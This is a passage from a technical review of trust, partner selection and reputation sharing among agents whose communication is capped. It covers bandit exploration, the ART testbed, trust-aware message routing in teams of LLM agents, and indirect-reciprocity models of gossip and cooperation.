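With 18 strangers, the chance that at least one would overtake agent 7 in its first four answers is 98 per cent. Agent 4 never queries any of them, so it never finds out whether one would.

A trust of 0.80 may rest on only three good answers, and one is enough to start the problem, since it lifts a partner to 0.67 while everyone else stays at 0.50. Suppose that partner gives good answers 60 per cent of the time, and agent 4 leaves only if its trust in the partner falls below 0.50. After the first good answer, the chance that agent 4 never leaves is 5/9, even if several of the strangers give good answers 90 per cent of the time.

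Whether agent 4 should try a stranger depends on how many queries it has left. Suppose agent 7's true rate is exactly 0.80. The first query to a stranger brings 0.5 good answers on average, a loss of 0.3. If agent 4 then somehow learned the stranger's true rate at once, it would switch whenever that rate was above 0.80. On average this adds

$$\int_{0.8}^{1}(p-0.8)\,dp=0.02$$

good answers to each later query, so it takes 15 of them to recover the loss. With 16 queries or fewer in total, no method of exploring can do better than break even. Real learning is slower. One simple rule is to query the stranger until it gives one bad answer or four good ones, and then settle permanently on whichever partner looks better. That rule pays only if agent 4 has at least 62 queries left. Sticking with a decent partner is therefore sensible in a short game and expensive in a long one.

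A stranger helps half the time, so trying one gives up an expected 0.30 good answers compared with asking agent 7. Asking for an opinion gives up the full 0.80 because it brings no help with the task, so the opinion has to be as useful as two or three trials. Suppose agent 3 reports ten good answers out of ten from agent 9. If agent 3 has a record of three good outcomes, Jøsang and Ismail's discount reduces the report to two good answers, and agent 9's score rises to 0.75, still below agent 7's. If agent 3 has a record of 18 good outcomes, the same report counts as six good answers, and agent 9's score rises to 0.875. Opinions are therefore worth a query mainly when they come from an agent the asker already knows well.

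### Bandit methods and their limits

Statisticians know this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. They measure a strategy by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of always playing the best machine. Three standard strategies avoid lock-in:

- An ε-greedy agent picks the best-looking partner except in a fixed share of rounds, when it picks at random.
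- An upper-confidence-bound agent adds a bonus to each estimate, larger for partners it has observed less, and picks the highest total.
- Under Thompson sampling, the agent draws one random value from its beta curve for each partner and picks the partner with the highest draw.

With a small allowance, these methods can explore too little or too much. An ε-greedy agent that explores in a tenth of its rounds tries each of 18 strangers about once every 180 rounds, so a stranger would need about 720 rounds to get the four trials required to overtake agent 7. Thompson sampling explores too much here. Each stranger's draw has a one in five chance of exceeding 0.80, so the chance that at least one of the 18 does so in the first round is 98 per cent. An agent with 16 queries would use most of them on strangers, although by the calculation above it should not explore at all.

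If every query uses the same amount of the budget, a cap fixes the number of plays. The problem changes when queries use different amounts. Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues (2012) point out in *Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget-Limited Multi-Armed Bandits* that the best plan may then combine several arms. Suppose agent 4 has 1,100 tokens and two partners. The first uses 200 tokens a query and is right 70 per cent of the time, and the second uses 300 and is right 90 per cent. Five queries to the first partner bring 3.5 correct answers on average and leave 100 tokens unused. Four queries to the first and one to the second use all the tokens and bring 3.7.

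Agent 4 would have to learn those success rates while spending the budget. Tran-Thanh and colleagues propose two policies for this and prove that the policies' regret grows only with the logarithm of the budget, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. That guarantee applies to large budgets and is of little use for 20 queries spread over 19 peers.

These methods also assume that each partner's success rate stays the same. As evidence accumulates, a low-regret agent queries the apparently worse partners less often, so it is slow to notice when one improves. A forgetting factor alone does not solve this, because it lets a neglected partner's trust drift back only to 0.50, which is still below agent 7's 0.80. Forgetting helps when the agent combines it with a confidence bonus or Thompson sampling, because it also makes the old estimate less certain and so more worth checking.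 The agent must then keep using queries for these checks throughout the game.

Other agents, unlike slot machines, can react to the agent querying them. Agent 7 might answer carefully until agent 4 queries it regularly, and then put in less effort. If the other agents all settle on agent 7 too, it may have no time to answer.

### The ART testbed

In 2005, *A Specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed* described a shared game for comparing trust methods. Agents appraise paintings for clients and may buy opinions from competing appraisers. Annual competitions ran from 2006 to 2008. The agents were conventional programs that computed trust by formula and chose their partners freely.

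Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, describe the agent that won in 2006. A client paid $100 for an appraisal, a competitor's opinion cost $10, and a competitor's assessment of a third agent cost $1. Accurate appraisers received more clients in the next round. Paintings came from ten eras, and each agent was better at some eras than others. An agent could also improve its own opinion by spending money on it. Relative to the painting's value, the standard deviation of its error was

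$$s+\frac{0.5}{C},$$

where $s$ ran from 0.1 for an expert to 1.0 for a novice and $C$ was the amount spent in dollars. Sellers could lie, or take the $10 and spend almost nothing on the opinion. Prices did most of the work of limiting communication. The only hard limit on opinions was that an agent could buy no more than one per painting from each competitor.

IAM, the winning agent, spent $4 on each of its own opinions, because spending more improved accuracy very little. It then ranked its competitors by estimated accuracy in the relevant era and added their opinions one at a time, stopping when the next one would reduce the variance of the combined appraisal by less than 15 per cent. Under that rule, it bought a first outside opinion unless the seller's variance was more than about 5.7 times its own. It stopped dealing with any agent that it was at least 95 per cent sure had lied.

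Five of the 17 entrants reached the final, which was ten games of 60 rounds each. IAM's average profit was about $131,600, 28 per cent more than the runner-up's. IAM found that only one competitor, Sabatini, was worth using as a supplier of opinions, and stayed with it. It received 10,601 opinions from Sabatini, whose errors were small, and fewer than 900 from the other three combined, whose errors were much larger.

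IAM bought no reputation information, and only one finalist bought any, which made up about 1 per cent of its costs. Teacy and colleagues give two reasons. The rules defined a reputation only as a number between 0 and 1, with no set meaning, and an agent with only four competitors could soon learn their behaviour for itself. The second reason would be much weaker for an agent with nineteen peers and one query a round.

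The size of IAM's victory is uncertain. Every finalist sent out more opinions than its competitors paid for, and Teacy and colleagues could not tell whether the testbed or the agents were at fault. If buyers had paid for every opinion sent, IAM's lead would have shrunk to 4 per cent. Neil, which spent 7 per cent of its costs on outside opinions, would have come second, and Joey, which spent nothing on them, third. Buying opinions evidently helped an agent that could tell good sellers from bad, but relying on its own judgement was a strong alternative.

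*Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers* (Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2008) also uses the testbed to test exploration directly. Its agent adds a bonus to each choice for what it might learn. To calculate the bonus, the agent draws many possible sets of competitor accuracies from its current beliefs and works out what each purchase would be worth under each set. Learning the truth is valuable in a given draw only if it would change the decision, either because an untested option turns out better than the current favourite or because the favourite turns out worse than the second choice. The bonus is the average gain over all draws.

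This agent played the finalists of the 2006 and 2007 competitions in games of 100 rounds. Another 40 agents sold opinions without competing. Five of them were very accurate, 20 were middling and 15 were almost worthless. The exploring agent earned more than 1.6 times as much as any finalist. A version with the same beliefs and reward formula but no bonus came tenth out of eleven. The two had equally good trust models, so the difference came from how they chose whom to ask.

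Teacy and colleagues designed this market so that exploration would matter. When very accurate sellers were as common as middling ones, their agent only matched IAM. They left opponents that change their behaviour over time to later work. An agent in this game could also explore without giving up a trusted seller, because it could buy from both a stranger and a trusted seller for the same painting. Under a cap of one query, it would have to choose between them. The bonus counts the gain from a single decision, so in the lock-in example it would raise a stranger's score only from 0.50 to 0.52, and agent 4 would stay with agent 7.

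### Routing messages in teams with a shared goal

Several recent systems cap the messages between LLM agents that answer questions as a team. Software decides which agents receive which messages, so the agents don't choose their partners. Apart from any saboteurs that the experimenters plant, the agents share a goal and gain nothing by withholding a good answer.

*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* describes DySCo, which lets each agent hear from at most $k$ others in a round. For every possible sender, DySCo adds up scores for past reliability, stated confidence, disagreement with the receiver and relevance to the task, then subtracts a penalty for message length. The receiver hears from the $k$ highest scorers. DySCo updates trust in an agent using a checker's rating of the agent's reasoning and the agent's agreement with the majority,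 so an agent that is right when most others are wrong can lose trust.

The main test used six agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with at most three rounds of discussion and $k = 2$. It used 300 questions from each benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the tokens used per question on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | GSM8K | LogiQA (logic) | StrategyQA (common sense) | Tokens |
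|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3 | 68.1 | 75.6 | 400 |
| All hear all | 82.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 14,800 |
| Two random senders | 80.5 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 4,200 |
| Two most trusted senders | 81.8 | 75.6 | 83.1 | 4,200 |
| DySCo | 84.3 | 78.5 | 85.4 | 4,500 |

Choosing senders by trust alone beat choosing them at random by only 1.1 to 1.3 points, about four questions in 300. The full score, which also includes disagreement with the receiver, added another 2.3 to 2.9 points. Removing the disagreement term lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 82.1 per cent, and removing trust lowered it to 81.5. Disagreement probably matters because a trusted agent that already agrees with the receiver can add little new information. Raising the cap from one sender to two improved average accuracy from 81.4 to 82.7 per cent, and a third sender added only 0.3 points.

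DySCo always picks the highest scorers, so it is vulnerable to lock-in. An agent that happens to be right early gains trust and is heard more, while others drop out of the discussion. The paper suggests ε-greedy exploration or a confidence bonus as a remedy, but the tested system had neither.

*TodyComm* deals with agents whose behaviour changes during the task. Six agents running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, discuss each question for four rounds. In the third or fourth round, some turn adversarial without warning and argue plausibly for a wrong answer. A neural network scores how useful each agent is as a communication partner, using what that agent and its neighbours have said so far. Software then adds links in order of the product of the two agents' scores, skipping any link that would exceed the cap or create a loop. Reinforcement learning trains the neural network on whether the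 team's final answer is correct.

The table shows accuracy when four of the six agents turn adversarial, with and without a cap on the messages each agent sends and receives. The second column gives the best result among four other ways of connecting the agents, all without a cap.

| Benchmark | Best alternative | TodyComm, no cap | Cap of one | Cap of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.4 | 64.7 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
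| ARC-Challenge (science) | 69.8 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 41.0 | 80.5 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 45.7 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 |

With four adversaries, a cap of one raised accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, most of all on MMLU, and lowered it slightly on MedQA. The gains probably arose because each of the two honest agents had only one honest colleague, so any second message it received had to come from an adversary. With only two adversaries, a cap of one made little difference, and a cap of two lowered accuracy on MMLU by 2.2 points. The MMLU percentages are consistent with a test set of 153 questions, so the largest gain, 5.9 points, would be nine questions.

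TodyComm's network learns from many practice questions with known answers, which agent 4 does not have when it meets nineteen strangers. The adversaries in TodyComm are also simple. They follow a fixed instruction to mislead and do not first try to earn a high score from the network.

*Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allocates a limited number of tokens by auction. Its system, DALA, keeps no trust scores. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much the message would help the team. The agent's bid is this prediction, adjusted for the average of that round's drafts and divided by the message's length. The auctioneer selects the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits the round's token limit. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value of the other agents' accepted bids.

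For example, suppose a round has room for 100 tokens. Message A takes 60 tokens and has a bid of 5, B takes 50 and has a bid of 4, and C takes 40 and has a bid of 3. The auctioneer accepts A and C, which fit together and have the highest total bid, 8. Without A, it would have accepted B and C, so A's sender pays B's bid of 4. C's sender pays nothing, because B would not fit beside A even without C. These payments reduce the agents' rewards during training, which teaches them to keep quiet when they have little to add.

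Fan and colleagues tested DALA on seven benchmarks. Every agent ran on an early GPT-4 model, and the necessary information was divided among the agents. DALA beat the best of eight other methods on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On GSM8K it scored 96.2 per cent using 6.2 million tokens. The strongest rival, which prunes links between agents, scored 95.8 per cent using 7.5 million, and a debate among agents scored 90.2 per cent using 22 million. The reduction in tokens compared with debate is much more impressive than the gain in accuracy over pruning.

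The agents communicated more when they had a larger budget. With 100,000 tokens for all of MMLU, they stayed silent 33 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the subject, and sent full messages 2 to 7 per cent of the time. With a million tokens, silence fell to 3 to 6 per cent and full messages rose to 31 to 49 per cent.

The auction depends on good estimates of what a message is worth. When Fan and colleagues replaced the trained network with a crude rule for setting bids, accuracy on MMLU fell from 84.3 to 75.8 per cent, below a single agent's 82.1 per cent. Self-interested agents might also bid high to send false messages, because the payment rule encourages each bidder to reveal what speaking is worth to itself, and a false message that wins a valuable contract may be worth a great deal to its sender.

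## How much reputation information cooperation needs

Among agents with their own interests, indirect reciprocity can sustain help only if others learn when an agent has refused to help and then refuse to help that agent. Biologists and economists have worked out how much the others need to know. In most of their models, agents meet at random and choose only whether to help, and a fixed rule assigns reputations based on their actions.

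### The minimum chance of recognising a defector

Suppose that whenever two agents meet, each can give the other a benefit $b$ at a cost $c$. Most agents help unless they know their partner is a defector. An agent knows its partner's reputation with probability $q$.

Two rule-followers earn $b-c$ each. A defector receives $b$ whenever its partner fails to recognise it, so it earns $(1-q)b$ on average. Following the rule earns more if

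$$b-c > (1-q)b, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q>\frac{c}{b}.$$

The same condition follows from the payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, which compares five mechanisms that can support cooperation.

A cap on lookups limits $q$. Suppose $b=3$, $c=1$, and each agent meets six partners a round. A rule-follower earns 6 × 2 = 12 a round. If each agent can look up one of its partners, chosen at random, $q$ is 1/6. On average, five of the six partners then help a defector, which earns 15. With two lookups, $q$ is 1/3, which equals $c/b$. Four partners help the defector, and it earns 12, the same as a rule-follower. With three lookups, three partners help it, and it earns 9. Agents in this game therefore need three lookups a round.

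Three lookups protect a group that already cooperates, but they may not be enough to get cooperation started. Let $x$ be the share of rule-followers, with defectors making up the rest. Rule-followers now waste help on defectors they fail to recognise, and they earn more than defectors only if

$$x(b-c)-(1-x)(1-q)c > x(1-q)b, \quad\text{or}\quad x>\frac{(1-q)\,c}{q\,(b-c)}.$$

With three lookups, more than half of the agents must follow the rule from the start. With four, more than a quarter is enough.

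This derivation assumes that reputations are accurate, and that agents choose their lookups at random and forget the results. Of these assumptions, forgetting matters most in a small group. An agent that remembers its results needs only 19 lookups to cover 19 peers, so $q$ climbs towards 1 even with one lookup a round. The condition is therefore hardest to meet in large groups, and in groups where agents change their behaviour or newcomers keep arriving.

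Cooperation also depends on whether agents know when the game will end. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* proves that if self-interested agents know which round is the last, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that still holds at every later point in the game) is to defect in every round, even when everyone sees every action. No one can punish a defection in the last round, so agents defect then whatever happened earlier. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Without a known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium if agents value a payoff in the next round at least $c/b$ times as much as the same payoff now. The same threshold applies to repeated play with a single partner.

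### Unrecorded acts and unavailable reputations

A communication cap can stop agents from recording what others do or from looking up those records. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) shows that these two limits have very different effects.

Suppose first that observers see only one act in five, and that an agent keeps its old reputation when no one sees what it did. A defection is then one-fifth as likely to damage the agent's reputation, but the damage lasts five times as long because the agent has to wait for someone to see it behave well. With $b=3$, a bad mark means losing help worth 15 on average. A one-in-five chance of losing 15 deters an agent as much as a certain loss of 3, so the condition for stable cooperation doesn't change.

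Suppose that someone records every act, but the donor knows the recipient's reputation only with probability $q$ when deciding whether to help. The total help lost is no longer the same, and the condition is again $qb>c$. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) introduced this version, in which the observers who judge the donor may not know the recipient's reputation either. Kim and Murase prove that full cooperation then requires agents to help recipients with unknown reputations and observers to approve of that help.

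So if agents can read only a few records, that limit does more harm than gaps in the records. But Kim and Murase's result rests on strong assumptions: the population is infinitely large, errors are very rare, everyone agrees on every reputation, and agents keep playing long enough for their reputations to reflect their behaviour. The last assumption fails in a short game. If observers see one act in 20, an agent that defects ten times and leaves has a 60 per cent chance of never being seen defecting.

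Punishment can make up for missing lookups. Suppose agents don't just refuse a known defector but impose a loss of $\beta$ on it, at a cost of $\alpha$ to themselves. A bad reputation now costs its owner $b+\beta$ per recognised encounter, and cooperation can be stable if

$$q(b+\beta)>\max(c,\alpha).$$

With $b=3$, $c=1$, $\beta=4$ and $\alpha=0.5$, one lookup for six partners is enough, since 7/6 is greater than 1. In theory, punishment lowers the group's payoff only slightly, because it deters defection and agents rarely carry it out. Kim and Murase find that this advantage disappears when errors often give good agents a bad reputation, or often stop them from helping when they mean to. Agents then punish so often that they may earn less than if everyone defected.

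### Image scoring and justified refusals

So far, agents have refused to help known defectors without losing anything. Whether that is realistic depends on how observers judge a refusal. Nowak and Sigmund proposed the simplest system, image scoring, in 1998. Under it, an agent earns a good mark for helping and a bad mark for refusing, whoever the recipient is.

Suppose agent 9 is a known defector and asks agent 4 for help. Agent 4 saves $c$ by refusing. But agent 5 sees only a refusal and gives agent 4 a bad mark, so the next potential helper turns agent 4 away and agent 4 loses $b$. Since $b$ is greater than $c$, agent 4 does better by helping the defector. If everyone reasons this way, no one punishes defection and cooperation breaks down. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) reports that later theorists found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once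 agents sometimes fail to help by mistake.

The remedy is to judge an act by the recipient's reputation as well. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) compares four ways of doing so, which the table shows. Each entry is the donor's new reputation.

| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
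| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Agent 9 has a bad reputation. Under simple standing, agent 4 keeps its good reputation whether or not it helps agent 9, so it refuses and saves the cost $c$. Under stern judging, agent 4 keeps its good reputation only if it refuses. Shunning also gives agent 4 no reason to help, but any agent that meets a bad agent becomes bad whatever it does, so one mistaken mark spreads from agent to agent. If the only errors are rare mistakes in assigning marks, half the population ends up with a bad reputation under shunning.

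Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for every norm of this kind that keeps cooperation stable. The judgement could depend on the donor's act and the current reputations of donor and recipient, which gives eight situations to judge as good or bad. The donor's choice could depend on both reputations, which gives four more situations in which to choose an act, so there are $2^{12}$ = 4,096 possible norms. Eight of them, the "leading eight", sustain cooperation and resist invasion by any other norm.

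All eight norms treat helping a good agent as good and refusing one as bad, whatever the donor's own reputation, and all allow a good agent to refuse a bad one without losing its good reputation. These rules fix five of the eight judgements. The other three are how to judge a good agent that helps a bad one, a bad agent that helps a bad one, and a bad agent that refuses a bad one. Each can be judged good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms, including simple standing and stern judging.

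These norms need more information than image scoring does. To judge agent 4's refusal, agent 5 must know agent 9's reputation at the time, and under six of the eight norms it may also need to know agent 4's earlier reputation. An agent with three lookups a round may need one of them just to interpret a refusal it has seen.

As long as everyone shares the same reputations, ordinary errors do little harm. For simple standing and stern judging, Kim and Murase give the required ratio of benefit to cost as

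$$\frac{b}{c}>\frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\mu_i)(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where $\mu$ is the chance of assigning the wrong reputation, $\mu_i$ the chance of failing to help when one means to, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that observers take a refusal for help. With all three at 5 per cent, the benefit has to be only 1.23 times the cost.

### When agents form their own opinions

Shared reputations require one record that everyone accepts. Without it, agents form their own opinions, and a single mistake can spread. Suppose agent 4 mistakes agent 12's help for a refusal and decides that agent 12 is bad. When agent 12 next asks for help, agent 4 refuses, as the norm requires. Everyone else still thinks well of agent 12, so they see the refusal as unjustified and decide that agent 4 is bad.

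*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated the leading eight under these conditions. Each agent in a group of 50 kept its own list of good and bad agents and updated it by the norm's formula. Each bystander had a 90 per cent chance of learning of an act, and anyone who learned of it had a 5 per cent chance of misreading it. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Agents couldn't talk to one another or choose their partners, but they could copy the strategies of agents who earned more. Followers of each norm competed against agents who always helped and agents who never did.

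Four of the eight norms, including simple standing and stern judging, survived less than 1 per cent of the time, and defectors took over. The population followed a fifth norm half the time, but its followers judged everyone bad and never helped. Two more norms lasted 24 and 30 per cent of the time. Only "consistent standing" did well, at 89 per cent. It resembles stern judging, except that when two bad agents meet, the donor regains a good reputation by helping. Even where consistent standing dominated, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent.

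Agents saw nine acts in ten, so lack of information cannot explain these failures. In a separate simulation of 90 agents, opinions formed under stern judging became effectively random, and agents could no longer tell cooperators from defectors. Stern judging had been one of the most successful norms when reputations were public, but it does badly here because two observers who disagree about the recipient always reach opposite verdicts on the donor, so every disagreement leads to another.

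Less rigid judgement helps cooperation last. In a mathematical model from a *Nature* paper, reported by the trade magazine *Lab Manager*, agents sustain cooperation by looking at several of a person's acts and forgiving some of the bad ones, a method the researchers call "look twice, forgive once". This method needs at least twice as many observations per judgement, a serious drawback when communication is capped. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets opinions and help take any value on a scale instead of being all or nothing. In that model, missing observations mainly affect how opinions settle and don't change the overall conclusion about whether cooperation is stable.

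### Why some agreement is necessary

Murase and Hilbe explain these results with one quantity, the probability that agent 5 thinks well of agent 9 given that agent 4 does. This probability is 1 when reputations are public. When opinions are statistically independent, it equals the overall share of good opinions. Opinions are independent when each act has a single observer who tells no one else about it. The twenty agents are close to this case if they never exchange opinions, since only the agent that sent a query sees whether the answer was useful.

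For independent opinions, Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a group following it cannot keep out every rare alternative. The proof looks at one deviant agent that helps others a fraction $x$ of the time. Because its own opinions are unrelated to those of its observers, it cannot time its refusals so that they look justified. Only the total amount of help matters, and the chance that others help the deviant is a straight-line function of it, $P_0+P_b x$. Its payoff is

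$$b(P_0+P_b x)-cx = bP_0+(bP_b-c)x.$$

The deviant earns most by helping everyone if $bP_b > c$ and by helping no one if $bP_b < c$. Helping selectively is never strictly best. If $bP_b = c$, every strategy earns the same, so nothing prevents other strategies from spreading by drift.

The theorem applies to a large population whose members meet at random, where some errors occur and everyone else follows one norm. It does not rule out a stable mixture of norms. Earlier work found that agents using simple standing can coexist with unconditional helpers and keep unconditional defectors from taking over, though no one knows whether the mixture resists every other strategy. Murase and Hilbe note that cooperation might also survive with another mechanism, such as dividing the population into groups.

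Partial agreement about reputations can be enough for cooperation, but a larger benefit $b$ does not always help in that case. Suppose everyone uses simple standing and sees every act, with rare and independent errors of judgement. When agent 4 thinks that agent 9 is bad, about half of the others think that agent 9 is good. If agent 4 refuses to help agent 9, it saves $c$ but loses its good reputation with half of its future partners, an expected loss of $b/2$. Refusal is worthwhile only if $b$ is less than $2c$. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, agent 4 should help everyone, and the norm collapses. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) analyses the same problem of private assessment, and Murase and Hilbe's limits match its results.

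### How much gossip restores agreement

Gossip can reduce disagreement about reputations. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculate how much gossip a group needs for cooperation. In their model, agents alternate between judging acts for themselves and gossiping. In each round of gossip, every agent picks a random peer for each member of the group and copies that peer's opinion of the member. After $T$ rounds in a group of $N$, the amount of gossip is $\tau=T/N$, and the probability that two agents disagree is $e^{-\tau}$ times what it was before the gossip.

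Under stern judging, a group that helps only agents in good standing can resist both unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors if two conditions hold. The ratio $r=b/c$ must exceed the minimum that public reputations would require,

$$r^*=\frac{1}{(1-2u_a)(1-u_e)},$$

and the amount of gossip must exceed

$$\tau^*=\ln\left[\left(2-\frac{r}{r-\frac{1}{2(1-u_a)}}\right)\frac{r}{r-r^*}\right].$$

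Here $u_a$ is the chance of misjudging an act, and $u_e$ is the chance of intending to help but failing. The amount of gossip required grows without limit as $r$ falls towards $r^*$, and shrinks as $r$ rises but never reaches zero.

Kawakatsu and colleagues also model gossip from a single source. In each period of gossip, one agent is chosen at random, and the others adopt each of its opinions with probability $Q$. This has the same effect as peer gossip of length $\tau=-\ln(1-Q^2)$. The table shows how many opinions each agent must copy in every period of gossip under both models, with twenty agents and both error rates at 2 per cent, assuming that one answer can carry one opinion about one agent.

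| $b/c$ | Gossip needed, $\tau^*$ | Opinions copied from random peers | Opinions copied from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 193 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 129 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 79 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 45 | 6 |

Making 79 queries between one set of observations and the next is a lot for an agent limited to one query a round. Consulting a common source takes about a tenth as many, because two agents that copy the same opinion agree at once, while two that copy from different peers may still disagree. But the source would have to answer about 150 queries, so a cap on answers would make this unworkable unless the source could post its opinions where every agent can read them. Agents would also need fewer queries, about five each, if a peer could send its opinions of the whole group in one answer.

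The source is a random member of the group and need not be especially well informed. Copying its opinions makes agents agree without making them more accurate on average. This agreement matters because observers who share a donor's view of the recipient can recognize the donor's justified refusals as justified.

The threshold has limits as a design rule. It applies to a large population in which reputations settle before agents change their strategies. Universal defection is also stable, so enough gossip can preserve cooperation but cannot create it. Murase and Hilbe extend the result to rivals with any rule for choosing whom to help, but not to rivals who judge others differently. Random errors in passing on opinions increase the gossip needed. A bias towards good reports reduces it by making opinions converge, and when errors are common, even a strong bias towards bad reports can do the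 same. Wu applies the idea to learning agents, whose opinions spread by averaging instead of copying.

### Who pays for the information

Reports benefit the whole group, but only the agents that make them spend the effort. An agent that never reports saves that effort and still enjoys the cooperation that other agents' reports make possible. *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer* (Suzuki and Kimura, 2013) raised this problem, and later theorists treat it as a central difficulty for indirect reciprocity. If no one penalises silence, evolution favours agents that stay silent, unless reporting takes negligible effort.

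In the example with six partners, cooperation could fail if agents stop reporting. Three lookups give $q=1/2$ if every lookup finds a record, but if only a share $s$ of the records exists, $q$ falls to $s/2$. Cooperation remains worthwhile until $s$ drops to two-thirds, so the first few agents to stop reporting do no visible harm. Below two-thirds, defectors earn more than cooperators.

Under a cap, each warning or request for an opinion takes the place of a request for help, even when messages are free. Competing agents may have another reason not to share, since useful information also helps their rivals. In *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, participants who decided whether to trust others shared information less often when sharing cost more, and also when they had to compete with one another.

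One solution is to treat silence as defection. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* adds a check before the game that gives a bad reputation to anyone who has not contributed to the cost of assessment. This stabilises cooperation under simple standing and stern judging, but someone has to carry out the check. Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016), in *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, consider specialised monitors that collect information and are funded by fees. The fees give monitors a reason to keep working, and a common monitor would also supply the shared opinions that the gossip model requires.

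### Cooperation with very small records

Under the leading eight norms, observers judge each act partly by the recipient's reputation, so they need gossip to agree on that reputation. They don't need this agreement if an agent's record counts only its own defections. Image scoring uses such a record and fails to sustain cooperation in the donation game, but it can succeed with other payoffs.

Let $g$ be what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, and $l$ what it gains by defecting against a defector. Each defection adds the same mark to its record, which lowers its future earnings by some amount $L$. The agent will cooperate with partners in good standing if $L$ is greater than $g$, and it will refuse known defectors if $L$ is less than $l$. Both can hold only if

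$$g<L<l.$$

In the donation game, defecting always saves $c$, so $g=l$ and no value of $L$ works. Some values do work when cooperation means putting resources into a joint project that fails unless both agents contribute. If the payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone, then $g$ is 1 and $l$ is 2. A mark that lowers future earnings by 1.5, which is between $g$ and $l$, makes agents cooperate with good partners and refuse bad ones.

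*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies agents who meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma and see only a small sample of each partner's past actions. A few agents always follow fixed strategies, so defections keep occurring even when everyone else cooperates. Let $g$ be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and $l$ the loss avoided by defecting against a defector. A sample of two actions can be enough to sustain cooperation when $g$ is less than $l$, but when $g$ is greater than $l$, seeing more actions does not help.

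In *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) reach a similar conclusion for records that count an agent's own defections. Two agents cooperate if each has fewer than a fixed number of recorded defections, which allows for occasional recording errors. With a limit of three, the record needs only four values: 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more. This rule supports cooperation in a large population of long-lived agents with few recording errors, provided that $l$ is sufficiently greater than $g$. Answering a query usually takes the same effort whoever asks, so such small records suit joint projects better than exchanging answers.

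## Gossip and shared ratings in groups of AI agents

Reputations can sustain cooperation in theory, and since 2024 researchers have tested whether real agents can learn or reason their way to it. Some experiments vary how widely opinions spread, and others vary whether they take the form of free text, a single bit, a list of past actions or a score. None tightly caps messages, so the experiments are relevant to capped groups mainly because they show how much information each arrangement uses.

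### How far opinions travel

Wu studies agents that share opinions with others within a set distance, the broadcast radius. They are learning agents, and each one trains its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. A formula computes every opinion. Each step of the game has four parts:

1. Agent $i$ watches the agents it can see. It gives agent $j$ a signal $\sigma$ of 1 for good conduct, −1 for bad conduct, or 0 if it saw nothing relevant. A signal other than 0 moves its opinion of $j$ from $o$ to $\alpha o+(1-\alpha)\sigma$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the old opinion.
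2. Agent $i$ replaces this opinion with the average of its own and those of all agents within the radius. With a radius of zero it hears from no one. With an unlimited radius, everyone ends up with the same opinion of $j$.
3. The program averages the whole population's opinions of $j$, then averages the most recent of these figures into a reputation $E_j$ between −1 and 1.
4. Agent $j$ learns from its payoff in the game plus $E_j$.

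Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9 and everyone is neutral about agent 9. Agent 4 sees agent 9 defect, and its opinion falls to −0.1. If it then averages opinions with three agents that are still neutral, all four end up at −0.025, so the other three now distrust agent 9 slightly, but agent 4 distrusts it less than before.

Wu's prisoner's dilemma has 15 agents and lasts 1,000 rounds. Every round, the program sorts the agents at random into new groups of five. Before acting, each agent sees its own reputation and its opinions of its four groupmates. Cooperation always earns a good signal, but defection earns a bad signal only from groupmates who cooperated, so two defectors do not judge each other.

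Agents trained without reputation consistently defected, while those with it cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds at all three radii Wu tested (5, 10 and unlimited). Wu suggests that gossip added little because each agent sees four others every round. After ten rounds, an agent has a 97 per cent chance of having met any given agent among the other fourteen.

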